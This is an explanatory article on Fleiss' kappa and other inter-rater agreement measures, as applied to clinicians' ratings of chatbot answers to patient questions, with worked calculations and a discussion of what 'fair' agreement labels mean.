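# Fleiss' kappa and human ratings of AI responses: what "fair" agreement means

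## What does it mean for raters to agree about an AI response?

Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, measures how much a group of people agree when they each sort the same items into categories, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Researchers now often use it to evaluate artificial intelligence, where the items are chatbot responses and the categories are points on a short scale, usually 1 to 5. A value of 1 means that all the raters agreed on the score for every response, and 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Researchers conventionally call values between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair".

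Low kappa values are common when people rate qualities such as empathy. The main result of such a study is usually that one AI system's answers scored higher than another's. Whether a low kappa undermines that result depends on how the raters disagreed.

In this report, a rater is a person who scores AI responses, a response is one piece of text being scored, and a Likert rating is a score on a short ordered scale.

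### A typical study

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, put 42 patient questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and collected 252 responses. They removed the chatbots' names, and five clinicians scored every response from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for empathy and marked each one as safe or potentially unsafe. A written guide defined the scores. For empathy, a 1 meant the answer was dismissive, insensitive or blaming, and a 5 meant it was consistently compassionate and supportive. The clinicians first practised on 30 other responses and discussed their disagreements. They then worked alone, and the researchers left the remaining differences in the data.

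The researchers averaged the five scores for each response and compared the systems on those averages. Gemini had the highest median for empathy at 4.6, four chatbots tied at 4.0, and DeepSeek had the lowest at 3.4. A Friedman test, which ranks the systems within each question and checks whether the ranks differ more than expected by chance, gave a p-value below 0.001. If the six systems were alike, differences this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such studies.

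Some other studies report plain means. *How Accurate Is AI?*, a comparison of chatbots' answers about incidental kidney tumours, reports mean accuracy scores of 3.86 for ChatGPT-4o, 4.30 for Microsoft Copilot and 4.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Others compare a chatbot with people. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* includes a 2024 experiment by Armbruster and colleagues in which 64 patients gave ChatGPT's answers a mean empathy score of 4.18 and physicians' answers 2.70.

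*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) found 15 comparisons of this second kind, and in 13 of them a chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. Eight of the 15 used a single 1-to-5 question. Only three reported any test of reliability, so a study that reports a low kappa provides information that most of these left out. A missing figure is not evidence that the raters agreed.

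### Why researchers report agreement

An average of five scores means little if the five raters were judging different things. Suppose one clinician counts an apology as empathy and gives the answer a 5, while another considers it padding and gives a 1. The mean is 3, which neither clinician thinks is right. Researchers report agreement figures to reassure readers that the raters were judging the same thing, and Yu and colleagues use theirs this way to support comparing the systems on averaged ratings.

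Agreement also matters statistically. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, treats each score as a true value plus measurement error. When raters differ a lot, the error is large and adds noise to any later comparison. Hallgren's concern is that a study will then miss a real difference, whereas readers tend to take a low kappa to mean that a reported difference is probably false.

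Agreement also depends on which quality the raters are scoring, so a single figure can't describe how well a panel agrees. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, an observational study in Lagos, four clinical raters scored answers that health workers had written with help from GPT. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 for completeness, 0.60 for accuracy, 0.56 for empathy and 0.50 for safety.

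### Percent agreement and the problem of chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of responses to which two raters gave the same score. With more than two raters, it is the share of rater pairs whose scores match. Percent agreement is easy to understand, but a high percentage can be misleading.

Two raters can agree on most responses without reading them. If each gives a 4 to a random 80% of the responses and a 5 to the rest, both will give a 4 to 64% of them (80% of 80%) and a 5 to 4% (20% of 20%), so they will agree 68% of the time. Agreement by chance rises as the scores become more lopsided. Hallgren points out that two people who assign a diagnosis at random to 10% of cases will agree on 82% of them. Chatbot scores tend to be lopsided because most answers from current systems are rated near the top of the scale.

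Bland gives a neater example in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. Observer A says "No" to 80 of 100 subjects. Observer B also says "No" to 80, and B's answers match A's on 80 of the 100 subjects. Observer C says "No" to everybody, and also matches A on 80. Percent agreement is the same for both pairs, although C has made no judgement about anyone.

Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by setting 0 at the agreement expected by chance and 1 at perfect agreement. In Bland's example, A and B get a coefficient of 0.37, and A and C get 0. The chance level is a baseline calculated from how often the raters used each score, and using it doesn't mean assuming that clinicians guess.

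Two older coefficients for two raters differ in how they set that baseline. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, uses each rater's own distribution of scores. Scott's pi, which William Scott proposed in 1955, pools the two raters' scores into one distribution.

The choice matters when one rater is more generous than the other. If one gives a 4 to 80% of responses and a 5 to the rest, while the other gives a 4 to only 40% and a 5 to the rest, chance agreement is 44% by Cohen's method and 52% by Scott's. Scott's pi is therefore lower for the same number of matches. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's approach to larger groups of raters, although it shares the name "kappa" with Cohen's statistic.

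### Agreement, reliability, validity and precision

Research papers often use "agreement" and "reliability" as if they were one word. They can come apart completely.

Raters agree about an AI response when they give it the same score. If two raters give every response in a study a 4, they agree completely, but their scores are useless for telling good responses from bad ones.

Reliability is how well the scores distinguish the responses from one another. If one rater gives three responses a 2, a 3 and a 4, and another gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5, the raters never agree on a score, but they put the responses in the same order with the same gaps. A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses. A constant difference between raters, like this one, counts as error in some versions of the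 ICC but not in others. Yu and colleagues used a version in which it does, and for empathy they got 0.552 for a single clinician's scores and 0.860 for the mean of all five.

In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinical experts whether chatbot answers to 15 emergency-care questions were empathetic and professional. The experts chose "agree" or "strongly agree" 72% of the time, but the ICC was −0.175. The ICC estimates a share of variance, which cannot be negative, but the estimate can be negative when raters' scores for the same question differ so much that the questions explain none of the variation. So the experts broadly approved of the answers but did not agree on which questions had drawn the more empathetic ones. The estimate is unreliable with only eight raters and 15 questions, as Gerhardinger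 and colleagues acknowledge. The experts also scored the three chatbots' answers to each question together, so the ICC cannot be used to tell which chatbot was the most empathetic.

Scores are valid if they measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, had three orthodontists score answers from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini without knowing which model wrote each one. Gemini scored highest on the English questions. Its answers averaged 547 words, about twice as long as the others', and across the study longer answers got higher scores (length and total score had a correlation of 0.75). Once Ozcan and Allaf adjusted for length, Gemini's lead on empathy disappeared.

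This could mean that the orthodontists mistook length for empathy, but a longer answer also has more room to acknowledge a patient's worry. No agreement coefficient could settle the question, because three people who all reward length will agree with one another very well. The same doubt applies to much of the literature. Of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, 14 used unvalidated measures of empathy, and none of the raters was the patient who had asked the question.

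Precision describes how little the gap between two systems' mean scores would change if researchers repeated the study with fresh responses. Suppose that scores scatter around each system's mean with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that System A leads System B by 0.3. With 25 responses from each system, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance error) is about 0.28, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 responses from each, the standard error is about 0.03, and the lead is about ten times as large as that. The same raters could score the responses in both studies and agree equally often in each.

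### Inconsistent raters and severe raters

Two raters can disagree because their scores vary at random. The same rater might give a response a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Tuesday, for reasons unrelated to the response. This random variation raises scores as often as it lowers them, so its effect shrinks as researchers average more scores.

Rater severity is a consistent tendency to score lower than other raters do, and averaging over more responses does not remove it. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and a resident scored the same chatbot answers to questions about eye problems. They agreed on empathy 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65, usually labelled "substantial", but the senior doctor's mean scores were significantly lower for accuracy, completeness and empathy.

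Whether a rater's severity distorts a comparison depends on which responses each rater scored. Suppose a lenient rater gives System A a 4 and System B a 3, and a severe rater gives them a 3 and a 2. Their scores never match, which lowers any measure of exact agreement, but both raters put System A ahead by one point, and so does their average. If the severe rater scores only System A and the lenient rater only System B, both systems get a 3 and the difference disappears. This is one reason to have every rater score every response. Hallgren notes that this arrangement, called a fully crossed design, lets researchers measure systematic differences between raters and allow for them.

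### Low agreement beside a significant difference

A study's results are easy to accept when its raters agree closely and it finds a significant difference between models. In *Reasoning Over Recall* (2026), for example, three student annotators rated the empathy of 50 responses from each of four language models. Fleiss' kappa was 0.78, and the models differed significantly.

Even experts don't reliably agree that closely. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts scored conversations on 21 components of empathic communication. Their agreement was only "fair" for six of them, as measured by a form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for close scores.

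Low agreement often accompanies a significant result. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026) asked five rheumatologists to rate answers from three chatbots and Google Search to 80 patient questions. Unlike the kidney clinicians, these raters had no training in how to score. The ICC for a single rheumatologist was 0.109, so only about a tenth of the variance in one doctor's scores came from differences between the responses. The ICC for the mean of all five was 0.379. The systems still differed significantly on empathy, mostly because Gemini did better than Google Search. In *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions*, on jaw surgery, three evaluators had an ICC of only 0.338 for overall quality, but Gemini, GPT and Claude differed significantly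 on that score (p < 0.001).

Neither a kappa nor a p-value is enough on its own to judge a comparison between two AI systems. Suppose a study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30 for empathy and a significant difference between the systems. One reader might reject the comparison because people who can't agree on what counts as empathetic can't say which system is more empathetic. Another might look only at the p-value and ignore the disagreement among raters. To interpret the 0.30, we first need to know how it is calculated.

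## How is Fleiss' kappa calculated?

Calculating Fleiss' kappa for a small table of scores takes only a few lines of arithmetic. The table below contains invented scores from four raters, who rated ten responses for empathy from 1 to 5. Five responses come from System A and five from System B.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Matching pairs (of 6) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
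| A1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.50 |
| A2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1.00 |
| A3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| A5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| B1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| B3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.00 |
| B4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.17 |
| B5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |

### Observed agreement

The calculation starts with the share of rater pairs that gave the same score to each response. Four raters make six pairs. On response A1, Rater 1 gave a 4 and the other three gave a 5, so three of the six pairs match and the agreement is 3/6, or 0.50. On A5, only Raters 2 and 3 match, so the agreement is 1/6.

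With many raters it is quicker to work from the number of raters who chose each score. If r raters score a response, and c₁ of them give it a 1, c₂ give it a 2 and so on, then

agreement on the response = [c₁(c₁ − 1) + c₂(c₂ − 1) + … + c₅(c₅ − 1)] / [r(r − 1)]

For A1 this is (1 × 0 + 3 × 2) / (4 × 3), which is again 0.50.

Observed agreement is the mean of these figures over all the responses. Here 30 of the 60 pairs of scores match, so it is 0.50. Agreement varied widely between pairs of raters. Raters 2 and 3 gave the same score to eight of the ten responses, while Raters 1 and 4 did so for only two.

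Fleiss' kappa counts pairs of raters who agree, but statisticians have no consensus on how to define agreement among more than two people, according to *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* (Moss, 2024). Hubert's kappa, for instance, counts a response as agreed only if every rater gives it the same score. In the example, that happens only on A2 and B3, and Hubert's kappa is 0.18. The two statistics can differ a lot, as they do for the psychiatric diagnoses that Fleiss used to introduce Fleiss' kappa in 1971, where Moss reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 and a Hubert's kappa of 0.17.

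### Chance agreement

To get the chance level, we put all 40 scores into one pool and ignore which response each belongs to.

| Score | Times given | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.175 | 0.0306 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.350 | 0.1225 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.325 | 0.1056 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.150 | 0.0225 |

Suppose someone draws a score at random from this pool, puts it back and draws again. The probability of drawing a 3 both times is 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.1225. Adding up the squared shares of all five scores gives the probability that the two draws match, which is 0.281 and is called chance agreement. On a five-point scale, chance agreement can't be lower than 0.20, its value when raters use all five scores equally often.

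### Kappa

Fleiss' kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most that it could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.500 − 0.281) / (1 − 0.281) = 0.219 / 0.719 = 0.304

So the raters achieved about 30% of the agreement that was available beyond chance, which by convention counts as "fair". They agreed half the time, although the 30% is easy to misread as how often they agreed.

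Calculating kappa from disagreement gives the same result. The raters disagreed on 50% of pairs, compared with the 71.9% expected by chance. They therefore disagreed about 70% as often as expected by chance, and kappa is 1 minus that ratio.

Kappa is 1 when all the raters agree on every response, provided that they used at least two different scores across the responses. If they gave every response a 4, observed agreement and chance agreement would both be 1, so the formula would become 0 divided by 0 and kappa would be undefined.

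A kappa below 0 means that pairs matched less often than the pooled scores predict. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf et al., 2016) calls this "inverse agreement", but kappa can be negative without one rater liking what another dislikes. If we keep only Raters 1 and 4 from the example, observed agreement is 0.20, chance agreement is 0.275 and kappa is −0.10. Rater 4 is more generous, scoring responses one point higher than Rater 1 on average and never lower.

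Zapf and colleagues give kappa's range as −1 to 1, but −1 is possible only with two raters. For r raters the lowest possible value is −1/(r − 1), which is −0.33 for four raters. Four raters would reach it if two of them gave a score of 4 and two gave a score of 5 on every response. A third of the rater pairs would then agree, while half would be expected to agree by chance.

In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of a handbook on rater reliability, the statistician Kilem Gwet objects to subtracting chance agreement. Some matches between raters may be due to chance, but nobody can tell which ones. Multiplying shares gives the probability of a match only if the raters' scores are independent. Scores given to the same text aren't independent, so the 0.281 is only a baseline.

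### What the formula assumes

Fleiss' kappa treats the scores as unordered categories. That suited Fleiss's 1971 data, in which psychiatrists sorted 30 patients into five types of diagnosis, because the diagnoses had no order. On an empathy scale, however, a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is, and the formula doesn't account for this. If we swapped the 2s and 5s in the example, A1 would have one 4 and three 2s, so its scores would differ by two points instead of one, but kappa would still be 0.304. Other coefficients count close scores as partial agreement.

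The formula also needs the same number of ratings for every response. Fleiss had to remove some ratings from the psychiatric data to get exactly six for each patient. The six raters could differ from one patient to the next.

Zapf and colleagues note that when a response is missing a rating, the only way to use Fleiss' kappa is to drop the whole response. In a small study, this can change kappa substantially. Suppose Rater 4 had skipped A2, one of the two responses on which everybody agreed. Dropping A2 would lower kappa from 0.304 to 0.229, even though no rater had changed a score.

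Leaving gaps in the data is worse. In a comment on Real Statistics, a tutorial site with a widely used spreadsheet for the calculation, a researcher described working with three other observers on 50 videos of a medical procedure. None of the four had watched every video. Observed agreement was 0.233 and chance agreement was 0.275, so kappa was negative, and the researcher asked whether the uneven participation was the cause.

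The category shares in the comment add up to 0.66 instead of 1, so about a third of the ratings were almost certainly missing, and the formula still divided as if all four observers had rated every video. If only two of the four rate a video and they agree perfectly, the formula gives that video an agreement of 2/12, or 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient, avoids this problem because it allows missing ratings.

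Fleiss' kappa treats the raters as interchangeable. *Large sample variance of kappa in the case of different sets of raters* (Fleiss, Nee and Landis, 1979) describes a design in which each subject gets its own set of raters, picked at random from a larger pool. Comparing Rater 1 with Rater 4 makes no sense in this design, because "Rater 1" is a different person on each row. The formula uses only the number of raters who gave each score, so shuffling the four scores within any row of the example leaves kappa unchanged.

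Sending each response to whichever crowdworkers are free comes close to this design. The diabetic kidney disease study by Yu and colleagues is not close to it, because the same five clinicians scored all 252 responses.

### Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and Conger's kappa

With two raters, Fleiss' kappa is the same as Scott's pi, which is often close to Cohen's kappa. In an example from Gwet's handbook, two raters sort 100 subjects into two categories and agree on 75. One rater puts 55 subjects in the first category and the other puts 40. Chance agreement is 0.490 by Cohen's method and 0.501 by Scott's, so Cohen's kappa is 0.51 and Scott's pi is 0.50. In the ten-response example, the gap is wider for Raters 1 and 4, whose scores are further apart. Their Scott's pi is −0.10 and their Cohen's kappa is −0.01.

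Anthony Conger extended Cohen's approach to more than two raters in 1980. Conger's kappa uses the same observed agreement as Fleiss' kappa but a different chance agreement. It calculates chance agreement for each pair of raters from those two raters' score distributions, then averages over all pairs. Calculating it requires knowing who gave each score, so it suits studies in which the same people score everything.

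In the ten-response example, Rater 1's mean score is 2.9 and Rater 4's is 3.9. These two would match by chance 21% of the time, compared with 31% for Raters 3 and 4. Chance agreement averages 26.8% over all six pairs of raters, compared with 28.1% when calculated from the pooled scores. Conger's kappa uses the pairwise average and is 0.317, while Fleiss' kappa uses the pooled figure and is 0.304.

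Fleiss' kappa is never higher than Conger's for the same scores, because pooling the raters' scores ignores differences in their habits and so raises the chance level. The two kappas are equal when every rater uses each score as often as the other raters do. Moss compares the two kappas on ratings of 50 breast cancer biopsies by four pathologists, who used the categories in similar proportions, and finds them practically indistinguishable.

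Conger's version therefore fits the design of most chatbot studies better, but switching to it is unlikely to turn a low kappa into a high one. Researchers can easily report both with irrCAC, a package that Gwet (2026) maintains for the statistical language R.

### How precise is a kappa of 0.304?

Another ten responses from the same two systems would give a different kappa. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a standard error and a 95% confidence interval built from it, but many have used the wrong standard error for Fleiss' kappa.

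The formula that Fleiss published in 1971 was incorrect. Fleiss, Nee and Landis replaced it in 1979, but they derived the new one on the assumption that the ratings are purely random. With p for the share of each score and S for the sum of p(1 − p) over all the scores, their formula is

variance = 2 × [S² − sum of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)] / [n × r(r − 1) × S²]

where n is the number of responses and r the number of raters. In the example S is 0.719 and the other sum is 0.328, so the variance is 0.0061. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.078.

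This formula doesn't include kappa, so any ten responses with four raters and the same totals (seven 2s, fourteen 3s, thirteen 4s and six 5s) get a standard error of 0.078, however much the raters agreed. That is fine for testing whether there is any agreement beyond chance, because the test assumes there is none, but it isn't a valid measure of precision when the raters do agree to some extent.

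In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, Gwet (2020) showed how much this matters by simulating seven raters sorting 3,500 subjects into five categories, with a true kappa of 0.561. He drew 100,000 random samples at each of several sizes, from 10 to 50 subjects, and calculated a 95% interval from each sample in two ways.

The 95% confidence intervals from the 1979 formula contained the true value only 60% of the time with 10 subjects and 56% with 50, so adding subjects didn't help. With 10 subjects, the formula gave an average variance of 0.0014, while the actual variance of kappa across samples was 0.0092. Intervals from Gwet's own formula contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

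Gwet's method gives each response its own kappa and looks at how much those values vary. For each response it takes three steps:

1. Put the agreement on that response into the kappa formula. For A2, where all six pairs match, this gives 1. For B4, where one pair matches, it gives (0.167 − 0.281) / 0.719, or −0.16.
2. Find how common that response's scores are in the pool, by averaging the shares of the scores it received. All four raters gave A2 a 4, and the share of 4s is 0.325.
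3. Subtract 2 × (1 − kappa) × (the figure from step 2 − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). This correction is necessary because each response also affects the chance level. For A2 it lowers the value from 1 to 0.92.

The ten corrected values average 0.304, which is the overall kappa. They range from −0.20 to 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.377. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 0.119, about 50% larger than the 1979 figure.

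For a sample this small, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.57. Using the 1979 standard error with the usual multiplier of 1.96, as the method on Real Statistics does, would give an interval of 0.15 to 0.46, which is much too narrow.

Moss derives variances for a broader family of coefficients and gets the same result as Gwet for Fleiss' kappa. He also finds that, in small samples, confidence intervals work better if we first transform kappa so that its distribution is closer to normal. One such transformation, the arcsine, gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.57 here. A guide for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, instead recommends bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new set of responses from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa each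 time.

More responses would narrow the interval. If other responses varied as much as these ten, estimating kappa to within 0.10 would take nearly 60 responses.

Rating more responses would not show how other raters would rate them, though. In another chapter of the handbook, *Agreement Coefficients and Statistical Inference*, Gwet explains that a standard error of this kind accounts only for the choice of subjects and treats the raters as fixed. The interval of 0.03 to 0.57 therefore describes how these four raters would agree on similar responses. Kappa could change a good deal with different raters. Without Rater 1, the most severe of the four, kappa for the remaining three is 0.53.

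### What the p-value for kappa means

Statistical software often prints a p-value beside kappa. It comes from a test of whether the true kappa is 0. In the example, 0.304 divided by the 1979 standard error of 0.078 is 3.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001. This is the proper use of that standard error, although ten responses are few for a method designed for large samples. (A test with Gwet's standard error gives a p-value of about 0.03.)

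A p-value of 0.0001 shows that the raters' scores are related to one another, but not that the raters agree well. We would expect related scores from almost any people who had read the same responses.

A large study can produce a very small p-value even when raters barely agree more than chance would predict. Suppose four raters scored 252 responses, the number Yu and colleagues collected, and used the five scores in the same proportions as in our example. A kappa of 0.05 would then have a p-value of about 0.001, although pairs of raters would give the same score only 32% of the time, compared with the 28% expected by chance.

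The p-value for kappa comes from testing whether the raters agree more than they would by chance. It is also separate from the p-value for a difference between two AI systems, which comes from testing whether one system scored higher, though a paper can report "p < 0.001" for both.

A more useful test compares kappa with a value that would matter in practice. Gwet's handbook describes a test that subtracts this value from kappa and divides the difference by a standard error that is valid when the raters do agree. To test whether the true kappa in the example is above 0.20, roughly where the "fair" band starts, we compare the difference of 0.104 with the standard error of 0.119. The difference is less than one standard error, so the ten responses can't show that agreement is at least "fair", although they give a p-value of 0.0001 against zero agreement.

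## Where does the label "fair" come from, and what does it tell us?

Two biostatisticians, Richard Landis and Gary Koch, introduced the label in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Most of the paper sets out a general method for testing how observers agree and disagree. Before applying the method to an example, they gave a name to each range of kappa:

| Label | Range of kappa |
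|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81–1.00 |
| Substantial | 0.61–0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41–0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21–0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00–0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0 |

They did this to keep their wording consistent. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and claimed only that they were useful benchmarks for discussing the example. The paper gives no reason for putting a boundary at 0.20 or 0.40.

### The original example

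The example was a 1953 study of multiple sclerosis, with 149 patients in Winnipeg and 69 in New Orleans. A neurologist in each city examined the local patients, and both later reviewed the written records of all 218. They put each patient into one of four classes: certain, probable, possible (50:50 odds), or a single class for doubtful, unlikely and definitely not. Some later accounts wrongly describe this as a two-class example.

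The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients, compared with the 28% expected by chance, so kappa was 0.208. They agreed on 48% of the New Orleans patients, and kappa was 0.297. Landis and Koch then recalculated kappa with looser definitions of agreement.

| What counts as agreement | Winnipeg patients | New Orleans patients |
|---|---|---|
| The same class only | 0.208 | 0.297 |
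| Also "certain" with "probable" | 0.328 | 0.332 |
| Also "possible" with "doubtful" | 0.408 | 0.386 |
| Any two neighbouring classes | 0.596 | 0.789 |

With the loosest definition, the neurologists agreed on 86% of the Winnipeg patients. Chance agreement also rose, to 65%, but kappa still went up to 0.596.

Much of the disagreement arose because the Winnipeg neurologist tended to choose "certain" more often. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of the Winnipeg patients certain cases, compared with 44 for the New Orleans neurologist. For 33 patients, the Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" and the New Orleans neurologist chose "probable".

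Both exact-match kappas count as "fair", although 0.208 does so only when rounded to 0.21, where the "fair" range begins. Landis and Koch didn't consider this a good result. They concluded that the diagnostic criteria were "not very distinct" as these two neurologists used them, and that agreement was "moderate" to "substantial" only under the loosest definition. Researchers who report "fair agreement (Landis and Koch, 1977)" as reassurance are using the word more favorably than Landis and Koch did.

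### Rival scales

Other statisticians have divided the scale differently. Douglas Altman's 1991 textbook kept most of the 1977 boundaries but merged the two lowest bands and changed some names. Bland prefers Altman's version, partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true.

Joseph Fleiss used only three bands in his textbook. A later edition, quoted in the course notes *Wonders of Biostatistics* (2012), describes values from 0.40 to 0.75 as "fair to good". Domenic Cicchetti's scale is for the intraclass correlation (ICC), and the test publisher Pearson (2017) uses it in a guide to one of its assessments. Klaus Krippendorff, who works on content analysis, gave thresholds for drawing conclusions from data instead of names for levels of agreement.

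| Scale | Bands | A value of 0.30 | A value of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Six bands, as above | Fair | Moderate |
| Altman | Up to 0.20 poor, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 good, 0.81 and above very good | Fair | Moderate |
| Fleiss's textbook | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.75 fair to good, above 0.75 excellent | Poor | Fair to good |
| Cicchetti (for the ICC) | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent | Poor | Fair |
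| Krippendorff | Below 0.667 discount the data, 0.667–0.80 tentative conclusions, above 0.80 firm conclusions | Discount | Discount |

The kappa of 0.304 in the ten-response example is "fair" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale but "poor" according to Fleiss's own textbook. Cicchetti's "fair" range starts at 0.40, the top of the "fair" range on the 1977 scale.

Some papers use two of these scales. *Functional movement analysis in patients with chronic nonspecific low back pain* applies Fleiss's labels to the ICC for a total score and the 1977 labels to the kappas for individual items. A value of 0.30 would therefore be "poor" for the total score and "fair" for an item. *Standardization for Ki-67 Assessment in Moderately Differentiated Breast Cancer* prints a similar pair of scales in one table.

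Landis and Koch described kappa as directly analogous to the ICC. The two coefficients needn't have identical scales, but it is hard to see why 0.30 should be acceptable for one and not for the other. The jaw-surgery study mentioned earlier had an ICC of 0.338 for overall quality, which is "poor" by Cicchetti's standard but would be "fair" by the kappa labels.

### Where the 0.80 threshold came from

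Krippendorff's thresholds look stricter and more principled than the 1977 bands because they concern what researchers can do with the data. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), traced the 0.80 threshold to his 1980 comment that, in content analysis, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be significant if reliability was below 0.80. Computational linguists later adopted the figure for a different purpose, checking the data they used to train classifiers.

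Krippendorff had also required that the disagreement be random. Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to test how much this matters. They generated 3,000 cases, each with a known correct label from a set of five, then added errors to the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases and tested it on the rest.

When the coder's errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even at low kappa. When the coder overused one label, the network learned that habit too, and its test scores were too high because the test data contained the same mistakes. This happened only at a kappa below about 0.55 when the true pattern was very strong, but it could happen even above 0.80 when the pattern was weak.

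Kappa thresholds have the same weakness when people compare two chatbots as when they train a classifier. Random scatter in the scores and a consistent preference for longer answers can produce the same kappa, but they have very different effects on which chatbot comes out ahead.

### The same scores can get different labels

A researcher can also change the label by merging rating categories, without changing anybody's judgement. *Measurement in Health and Disease* includes a table in which a general practitioner and a health visitor each sorted the same 366 cases into "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". Kappa was 0.13. Merging "poor" with "fair" raised it to 0.19, and merging "good" with "excellent" as well raised it to 0.31, which moved agreement from "slight" to "fair" on the 1977 scale.

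The effect is larger in the ten-response example. Suppose we care only about whether a response was empathetic, and count a 4 or 5 as "yes" and anything lower as "no". All four raters now agree on seven of the ten responses. Observed agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.85 and chance agreement from 0.281 to 0.501, so kappa for the same 40 scores rises from 0.304 ("fair") to 0.70 ("substantial").

Both figures are correct, because the raters agreed well about which responses were above the middle of the scale but disagreed about exact scores. However, the 1977 bands don't adjust for the number of categories, so their labels can't be used to rank a study with a yes-or-no question against one with a five-point scale.

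The choice of coefficient can matter just as much. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, calculated 20 coefficients for four data sets and found that the label for a single data set could range from "poor" to "almost perfect", depending on the coefficient. An author could therefore get a better label by choosing a different coefficient.

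Yu and colleagues reported two ICCs for empathy. On Cicchetti's scale, the ICC for a single clinician (0.552) is "fair" and the ICC for the mean of all five clinicians (0.860) is "excellent". Reporting either label would be honest, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell which ICC it describes.

### How probable is the label?

All of these scales have another weakness: they don't account for the uncertainty in the estimate. In *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, another chapter of the handbook, Gwet argues that a coefficient's size isn't enough to justify a label, because a small study can produce a high value by chance. A coefficient of 0.50 may deserve to be called "moderate" in a study with 25 subjects, three raters and four categories, but it isn't significantly different from zero in one with ten subjects, two raters and two categories. Gwet also simulated raters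 who assigned categories at random, and found that the usual method could label their agreement "excellent".

As an alternative, he keeps the bands but calculates the probability that the true value lies in each one. He assumes that the true value follows a bell curve centred on the estimate, with the standard error as its spread. He then adds up the probabilities from the top band downwards and uses the label of the first band at which the total passes 95%.

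For the ten-response example, with a kappa of 0.304 and a standard error of 0.119, the probabilities are:

| Band | Probability of this band | Probability of this band or a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial or almost perfect | 1% | 1% |
| Moderate | 20% | 21% |
| Fair | 60% | 81% |
| Slight | 19% | 99% |
| Poor | 1% | 100% |

"Fair" is the most probable band, but there is only an 81% chance that agreement is "fair" or better, so the label under Gwet's rule is "slight". If further responses varied as much as these ten and kappa stayed the same, it would take about 36 responses for the label to be "fair".

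The rule would also downgrade the agreement in the example Landis and Koch used when they introduced the bands. Their standard errors were about 0.050 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.079 for the New Orleans patients. The chance that the true kappa was above 0.20 is about 56% for Winnipeg and 89% for New Orleans, so agreement in both groups would be "slight".

The rule can also lower the label for a high value. The guide to Gwet's software gives an example with a coefficient of 0.775, calculated using a relative of kappa called AC1. This would otherwise be "excellent" on Fleiss's scale, but the probability that the true value is above 0.75 is only 54%, so the rule puts it in the middle band. On the 1977 scale, Gwet labels it "moderate" instead of "substantial".

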